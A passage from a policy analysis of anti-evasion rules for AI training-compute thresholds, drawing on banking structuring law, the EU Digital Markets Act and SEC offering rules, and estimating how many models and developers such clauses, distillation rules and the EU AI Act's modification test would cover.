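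Five of the nine justices agreed with him, because the penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". They pointed out that people may split deposits because they fear burglars, want to hide money from a former spouse or hope to avoid a tax audit. They also noted that the court had accepted in 1873 that someone could lawfully avoid an 1862 stamp duty on checks of $20 or more by writing two checks for $10. The four dissenters replied that anyone who knows about the reports and sets out to defeat them already has fair warning. They thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, but the majority thought juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

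According to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because agents had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew the law. Agents had finished those investigations before anyone expected to need such evidence, so the dropped cases are a poor guide to how new ones would have gone. Congress removed the requirement in September 1994, about eight months after the ruling. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

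Proving that a large AI developer knew about a compute threshold would be easy, since it employs lawyers to track such laws. Proving that it trained in stages to avoid the threshold would be harder, because developers have many ordinary reasons to train that way.

### How the offence reached people with lawful money

The government could also take structured money through civil forfeiture, which targets property and does not require a conviction. Ratzlaf's victory would not have protected people from forfeiture, because Congress had not limited it to willful violations. Agents of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, needed probable cause to seize an account. To keep the money, the government had to show that structuring had more likely than not occurred.

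The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reviewed a random sample of civil seizures made mainly on the ground of structuring in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The sample contained 301 investigations after the auditors removed five unsuitable cases.

| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Illegal source of money, or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Lawful source, with tax violations | 21 |
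| Lawful source, with no other violation | 231 |
| Not enough information | 23 |
| Total | 301 |

The money had a lawful source in 252 of the 278 cases that the auditors could classify, or 91%. If all 23 unclear cases had involved illegal money, the share would still have been 84%. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases with no other violation. These figures cover only the cases the IRS chose to pursue through civil seizures, not everyone who splits deposits. The auditors also counted money as lawful when they found no evidence of another offence, so some of it may have been illegal.

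The offence covered many of these people because it depends on an intention to avoid a report, whether or not the report would have revealed a crime. The auditors had interview records for 229 account owners from the whole sample, and 141 of those owners knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted staying below $10,000 on purpose. They seem to have committed the offence even if they had committed no other crime. Some owners wanted to avoid paperwork or bank fees, or said that a friend or bank employee had advised them to make smaller deposits.

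Other owners may not have committed the offence. According to the interview records, 59 of the 229 did not know that any form was required. Fifty-four, possibly including some of the same owners, gave reasonable explanations, such as insurance policies that limited how much cash they could handle. In 43 of those 54 cases, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation.

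Agents relied mainly on patterns, such as deposits just below $10,000 or on consecutive days. They held 92% of the interviews after seizing the money. In 29% of the cases with suitable documents, the pattern included some transactions above $10,000, which suggests that the customer was not consistently avoiding reports. Owners could contest the seizure in court, but a judge ruled on only one of the 252 cases with lawful money, and the government lost it because it had filed too late. For most owners, a suspicious pattern therefore decided the outcome, much as a mechanical test would have, but the consequences were far heavier than those of a bank's form.

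The IRS said the law let it seize structured money whatever its source, but in October 2014 it stopped pursuing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. The number of IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. The IRS later wrote to about 1,860 owners to explain how they could ask for their money back. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that it had reviewed requests in 256 further cases that had gone through the courts.

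Congress wrote the restriction into the U.S. Code in 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another crime. An owner can demand a hearing and gets the property back unless a court finds probable cause for both the structuring and the link to other crime. The limit applies only to IRS seizures, so splitting up legally obtained money to avoid a report is still a crime.

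A purpose requirement in an AI law could have the same weakness. It would cover a developer that split the training of a harmless model only to avoid paperwork. The equivalent of the 2019 amendment would punish a split only if the combined model also had the advanced capabilities that concerned the legislature.

### Splitting online services and share offerings

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run very large online platforms. One of its thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company whose service had 60 million users could try to avoid this threshold by dividing it into two services with 30 million each. Article 13, as reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, forbids dividing a service by contractual, commercial, technical or other means "in order to circumvent"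 the thresholds. If the European Commission suspects a company of doing this, it can demand information and can still designate the company as a gatekeeper.

The European Commission says it carefully assesses any attempt at circumvention, but there appears to be no public decision against a company for splitting a service to stay below the thresholds. This is weak evidence about whether the clause deters anyone, because there have been few occasions to apply it. By April 2026 the Act covered only seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026).

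The Commission has settled at least one dispute about splitting without examining motives. In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs. The Commission treated them as a single service. A good definition of a model could similarly resolve many disputes about split training runs. If two runs trained the same weights, a regulator could count them together without asking why the developer had separated them.

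US securities law combines a mechanical test with an intent test. A company that offers shares to the public must normally register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but many smaller or private offerings are exempt, so a company might divide one large offering into several exempt ones. Since 2021, the SEC's Rule 152 has generally treated offerings more than 30 days apart as separate. This safe harbour, a set of conditions that guarantees a particular legal treatment, previously required a gap of six months. An honest company can usually rely on the 30-day gap, but the rule does not protect a plan or scheme to evade registration, so the SEC can still pursue a deliberate split.

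### Intent in today's compute laws

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws are mechanical tests. None of these laws appears to have an express clause against arranging training to avoid the threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer includes someone who "intends to use" enough compute, but this refers to the size of the planned run, not the developer's motive. The EU's guidelines forbid deliberately underestimating compute, which is a rule about honest reporting.

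The chip controls are different because they are part of the US export regulations, which include a general ban on actions taken with intent to evade them. Even so, BIS responded to Nvidia's A800 by changing the limits. Selling a chip that met the 2022 rule was lawful, just as it was lawful to pay with two $10 checks to avoid the old stamp duty. A general ban on evasion is more useful against false paperwork or hidden buyers than against products designed to comply.

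### Limiting a clause on split training runs

Drafters can limit incidental coverage in several ways, but each limit gives evaders something to exploit.

A clause with a purpose requirement would not cover the company that returned to its model a year later. A regulator could look for evidence against the company that split its run, such as a single plan for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, one reservation of chips for both halves, or messages about the threshold. A careful evader would approve each half separately and record a technical reason for the break, such as testing the model halfway. The clause should also require an actual split, so that it does not cover a company that shortens a run to stay under the threshold.

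A minimum amount would exclude small contributions, as the EU's one-third rule does for companies that modify someone else's model. The minimum would have to apply to the combined contributions of a developer and its affiliates to the model, as with chains of modifications. Otherwise, if the minimum were 10^24 FLOP, a developer could avoid the rule by dividing 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into 134 stages of about 9 × 10^23 each.

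A time window would add runs together only if they were close enough in time. The choice of period matters. When *Ratzlaf* was decided, the US gift tax limit applied to each calendar year, so a taxpayer could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without having to report either gift. A law that counted compute by calendar year would give developers a reason to train half a model in December and half in January. A rolling window, which covers any 12 consecutive months, would prevent this.

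A developer could still wait for a rolling window to pass, so its length should reflect how long training takes. With 30,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP takes about three months. Under a 30-day window like the SEC's, a developer could pause for 31 days halfway through and finish in four months. A 12-month pause would hurt the developer much more, because competitors would release better models in the meantime. But a longer window also covers more developers that return to an old model for ordinary reasons.

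Drafters could also write a safe harbour for training runs that start from new random weights, which would protect a developer that trains a series of unrelated models. But an evader could qualify by distilling its first model into a second one that starts from new random weights. An exception for deliberate evasion, like the one in Rule 152, would address this, but the regulator would then have to prove purpose again, and honest developers would be less certain of their protection.

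A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The law could presume that two runs belong together if they trained the same weights within two years, unless the developer shows that it planned them independently. This makes sense because the developer has the records. The company that returned to its model could produce the dated decision to do more training. But an evader could prepare similar documents in advance, and an honest start-up with poor records might fail to prove its case.

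Banking law uses the two tests for different purposes. The mechanical rule on same-day deposits only requires a form to be filed, so its errors do little harm, while a person can go to prison only if prosecutors prove intent to evade. An AI law could similarly use mechanical tests to decide who has to report or document a model, and reserve extra penalties for developers that split a run on purpose. This works less well when covered companies have to do expensive work, such as evaluating a model and reducing its risks.

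### Rebutting the EU's presumption

The EU already has a rebuttable presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it concerns the model's capabilities, not the developer's motives, so a provider can't rebut it by proving that it crossed the threshold by accident.

The procedure begins when the provider notifies the European Commission. The provider must report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. With the notification, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The most direct way is to show that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The provider should include test results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools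 the model will use.

The provider must produce evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the Commission intends to reject them, it first sends a draft decision, and the provider has a right to respond and to see the file. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision.

The systemic-risk duties end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the provider's arguments, and the guidelines set no deadline for that decision. A provider that crossed the threshold in March and had its arguments accepted in September would have spent six months under duties that its model did not warrant.

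A provider might try to escape the rules by choosing tests on which its model does badly, but the Commission can consider other evidence. If the Commission accepted a provider's case based on incomplete or misleading information, it can reverse that decision. The provider must also notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

The Digital Markets Act has a similar standard for companies that meet its thresholds but argue they are not gatekeepers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, calls this standard asymmetric because the Commission can dismiss substantiated arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A strict standard saves the Commission from testing every model itself, but it also means that a provider with mixed test results will probably remain covered, even if its model is more likely than not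 to fall short of the frontier.

A gatekeeper can also stop being covered by the Digital Markets Act if its numbers fall below the thresholds. In 2025 the European Commission for the first time removed a service from a company's designation because the service no longer met them. An AI provider has no equivalent option, because a model's cumulative training compute never falls. The guidelines describe the rebuttal as part of the original notification and compare the model with the most advanced models at that time. They allow later reassessment of models that the Commission itself designated, but don't explain how a provider could seek reassessment of a model that crossed the compute threshold and has since fallen behind the most advanced models.

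## How many more models and developers are covered

Counting more compute behind each model has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Let N(T) be the number of models trained with more than T FLOP. If a clause multiplies the compute attributed to every model by k, a model crosses the threshold once its original total exceeds T/k. The clause therefore adds:

N(T/k) − N(T)

A k of 1.2 roughly matches a rule that counts discarded synthetic data, since counting it raised the total by 21% in the earlier example. A k of 10 represents Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

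### The count in mid-2025

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, lists 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list runs to mid-2025, and the models come from 12 developers. Only two of them are estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at about 1.5 × 10^26.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | k | Models added | Developers added |
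|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 1.2 | 3 to 8 | Perhaps 1 or 2 |
| 10^25 | 33 | 10 | Roughly 40 to 70 | About 20 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 10 | 23 to 31 | 8 to 10 |

For the 10^26 threshold, a k of 1.2 lowers the effective threshold to 8.3 × 10^25, and no listed model has an estimate between the two. The nearest is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, which would be covered only with a k of about 1.6 or more. With a k of 10, all 31 remaining models cross the threshold. Eight of them, all from OpenAI and Google, have no numerical estimate and may already exceed 10^26, so the clause might add as few as 23 models and eight developers.

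The results for 10^25 are rougher because the list gives no estimates for models below that figure. Six of the listed models fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. If models are about as common just below the threshold, a k of 1.2 adds about six. Another estimate uses how quickly the count rises as the threshold falls. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives at least 324 models above 10^23, about ten times as many as above 10^25. At that rate of increase, a k of 1.2 would add three models, and at the steeper rate between 10^26 and 10^25 it would add eight.

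The clauses add fewer developers than models, because some of the added models come from companies that already have a model above the threshold. Meta's video generator, Movie Gen, used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, but Meta is already covered because of Llama 3.1-405B. Yi Lightning, also below the threshold, would add a new developer.

With k at 10, the effective threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Interpolating between the counts at 10^23 and 10^25 gives about 100 models above 10^24, or about 70 if the count at 10^23 includes only the 156 models that Epoch AI considers notable. The same method would have given 15 models at the end of 2023, when the actual count was 19, so it may underestimate. The estimate of about 20 added developers comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, who counted fewer than 20 organisations above 10^25 and fewer than 40 above 10^24.

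All the figures for k = 10 overstate the effect of a distillation clause, because they assume that every model has a teacher. If only half of the models between T/10 and T were distilled, the clause would add half as many models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, was trained with an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but Anthropic's chief executive has said that its training did not involve a larger model, so a distillation clause would not change whether it is covered.

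### What undisclosed compute does to the estimates

Most developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI describes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out, so as many as 55 could be above the threshold. There are at least about three times as many of these uncertain models as a k of 1.2 would add. In its wider database, Epoch AI expects its "confident" records to be accurate to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

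For some models, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

For distilled models, the method would count some compute twice. A student that learned from a strong teacher gets good test scores, so an estimate based on those scores already includes some of the teacher's compute, and multiplying the estimate by 10 would add it again.

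This uncertainty mostly affects outsiders. Although compute can be difficult to measure, a developer knows its own much better than outsiders do and can usually tell whether a counting rule takes it over the threshold. Outsiders can't say with confidence how many developers cross the threshold this way.

### Larger training runs under a fixed threshold

Coverage is also growing because developers keep training larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed fixed thresholds by 2028, without accounting for anti-evasion clauses.

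The projection starts with the total compute available for AI, which is expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth and a historical rate of 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the forecast. The projection also assumes that developers will use 40% of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

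Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for about 90% of training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest accounted for about 9%. They assumed this pattern would continue. They varied the share used by the single largest model, mostly between 5% and 50%. They then drew imaginary models from each size range until the compute ran out, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

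| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The numbers are cumulative, so they include old models that developers may no longer offer.

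Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is limited support, because they built the method using data from those years. Early results from later years are more useful. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and 33 by mid-year, so the total had already passed the low end of the range forecast for December.

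The 2026 forecasts can be checked most clearly at the highest threshold, 10^27 FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, so no publicly known model had reached 10^27. A count of zero is within the forecast range of zero to five but below the median of two. Developers disclose so little that an unknown model may well have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's list of 33 models stops too early to test the 2026 forecasts for the two lower thresholds.

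A month after Kumar and Manning published their forecast, Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slowest scenario and about 80 in its fastest. The scenarios differ in spending on the largest training run, the number of models released each year and how many models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they rely on the same database, so any gaps in it affect both.

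Kumar and Manning say fewer models could be regulated than they forecast, because some Chinese models may never be available in Europe or America and video generators may not count as general-purpose. The EU may also exempt models released before its duties began, and companies may hold back models to avoid regulation. The number could also be higher, because the database leaves out less notable models and the forecast excludes companies that modify someone else's. Epoch AI's projection likewise counts all models that share one large pre-training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once.

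Both forecasts leave these modifications out, so they mainly show growth that would happen without an anti-evasion clause. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 54 between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026. A k of 1.2 would add about seven more by then. At the 10^26 threshold, growth adds 24 models over the same two years, and a k of 1.2 would add another two to five. Larger training runs therefore add several times as many models as a broad count of training stages would.

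A tenfold adjustment, if applied to every model, would add about 53 models at the 10^26 threshold at the end of 2026, more than twice as many as the law would otherwise cover. Without the adjustment, the number of covered models would not reach that level until about the end of 2028.

For a single developer, the two adjustments mean earlier coverage. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer whose largest run grows at that rate would cross a threshold about six weeks earlier if k is 1.2, and about 17 months earlier if k is 10.

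Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet it from 2025 to 2028. Legislators worried about the growing number of regulated models would therefore achieve more by updating the threshold than by removing an anti-evasion clause with a small k.

### How many modified models pass the one-third test

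Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosts many fine-tuned versions of other people's models. Few are likely to come near the EU's limit of a third of the original model's training compute. For example, fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Even the EU's lowest substitute limit, used when the original compute is unknown, is about 14,000 times higher. Reaching it with the same model would require training on about 700 billion tokens.

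The European Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first and more later, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. At least two have since passed the limit, according to figures from their developer, Cursor, which sells AI software for programmers.

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published openly. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original model, or about nine times the one-third limit.

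Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor first continued pre-training on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

Composer 2.5 followed in May. It started from the same model and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor says it contributed 85% of the total compute, which is about 5.7 times the compute used to train the starting model and 17 times the limit. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

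Cursor had a reason to emphasise its own contribution, because users had just criticised it for not mentioning Kimi. Cursor also doesn't explain how it measured compute. If it compared chip time, for example, the figures could overstate the number of operations in reinforcement learning, where chips often work less efficiently. But the figure for Composer 2 would have to be about nine times too high for the modification to fall below the limit.

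Composer 2.5 may also exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so training it on D tokens takes about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × D FLOP. If Cursor used 5.7 times that amount, its own training exceeded the threshold as long as Moonshot trained Kimi on more than about 9.2 trillion tokens. This seems likely, since the compute figure for Qwen-2.5 72B, an older model, implies that it was trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

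Cursor is therefore a poor example of a developer covered incidentally. It did most of the training itself, at a scale the EU wanted its rules to cover, and the one-third test only prevents it from avoiding responsibility on the grounds that it started with someone else's model. Cursor could still argue that a model specialised in programming is not general-purpose. Neither its announcements nor eWeek's report mentions a regulator treating it as a provider.

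The question may soon matter less for Cursor, which is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the new model would exceed the ordinary threshold of 10^26 FLOP on the same assumptions about Kimi, and the law could cover it without any rule on modifications.

### A closer case

Thomson Reuters, which sells information services to lawyers and accountants, is closer to the threshold for coverage. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists improved Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B. The model's average score on the company's own tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5.

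The additional training took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This fits the reported hardware, since 368 Nvidia B200 chips at 30% utilisation would perform about that many operations in three weeks. The final run cost less than $450,000.

Thomson Reuters passes the one-third test only if training the original model, Qwen3.5-397B, took less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so this would mean Alibaba trained it on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba probably used more, since it trained its older model on 18 trillion, and in that case Thomson Reuters is not a provider.

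The result changes if Thomson Reuters can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the substitute limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Thomson exceeds by a factor of about 14. A company that can make the estimate above should not need the substitute, but its result still depends on the original compute, which only Alibaba knows for certain. If Thomson Reuters did become a provider, its duties would cover only its own changes.

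Chen and colleagues argue that many kinds of institutions could do the same, which would mean many more modifications of this size. They put the total cost of development, including staff and experiments, at about $40 million. A firm in this position is much smaller than a frontier developer but could probably afford to document its changes.

If a court decided that a modifier must count the original developer's compute, California's rules could reach many more firms, but only once there is an open model above 10^26 FLOP. Both models above that figure on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were closed, so nobody could have downloaded and fine-tuned them. The largest open model on the list was Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The broad reading would have added hardly any firms at that time, but a single open release above 10^26 FLOP could make every company that fine-tunes it a possible frontier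 developer. The formula with k doesn't capture this, because one original model may have thousands of modified versions.

### When the EU raised its lower threshold

The European Commission has also narrowed coverage. Its consultation draft would have presumed that a model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP was general-purpose, while the final guidelines use 10^23. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, this raised the compute cost at which a developer might be covered from about $7,000 to $70,000.

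Epoch AI lists 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the count roughly triples each time the threshold falls tenfold between 10^25 and 10^23. If that pattern continued, there would have been about 1,000 models above 10^22, and the change would have removed about 700. The real number may be much higher than this rough estimate, because such databases are most likely to miss small models. The change affected only the lighter duties for general-purpose models, but it removed far more models from those duties than a k of 1.2 would add at the systemic-risk threshold.

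The European Commission narrowed the rule for modifiers at the same time. Under the draft, anyone who modified a general-purpose model with more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have become a provider, whatever the size of the original model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Thomson would have exceeded that limit about 140 times over. The final guidelines instead compare a modification with the original model, which probably leaves Thomson out.

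### The burden, and the missing cases of evasion

Even companies that stay below a limit may have extra work. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises businesses that modify models to track their changes continuously, in case several small changes together amount to a new model. Many of these businesses will never become providers, and counts of models above a threshold leave them out.

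Kumar and Manning also warn that a growing number of covered models could strain regulators' ability to enforce the rules. They suggest either lighter duties for less risky models or a narrower scope. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators will have to handle many more models or raise their thresholds over time. Both concerns mainly apply to fixed thresholds, since neither forecast measures what an anti-evasion clause adds.

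Cohere and the opponents of SB 1047 have focused on which models the rules cover and who is responsible under them. Pistillo and Villalobos, who want stronger clauses, expect few organisations to be affected. Their expectation is convincing for developers with very large training runs, but much less so for rules that depend on the compute used to train a teacher model or an original model.

None of the studies, legal analyses or company reports discussed so far identifies a developer that a compute law covers only because of an anti-evasion clause, or one that split, distilled or modified a model to stay below a training threshold. The laws are recent, and the EU's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there has been little time for either kind of case to appear.

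Evasion would also be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. Neither has an independent technical way to check that a developer disclosed every relevant run, or that it did not use distillation, fine-tuning or distributed training to get around a threshold. Outsiders may also know little about how a model was made. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, and the company confirmed the connection only after users noticed references to Kimi. There is no evidence that Cursor was trying to avoid a threshold, but a developer trying to do so could leave out the same information.

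Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips are the best-documented response to a compute limit. Outsiders could recognise that response from the chips' published specifications, but a developer can sell access to a model without publishing how much compute it used.
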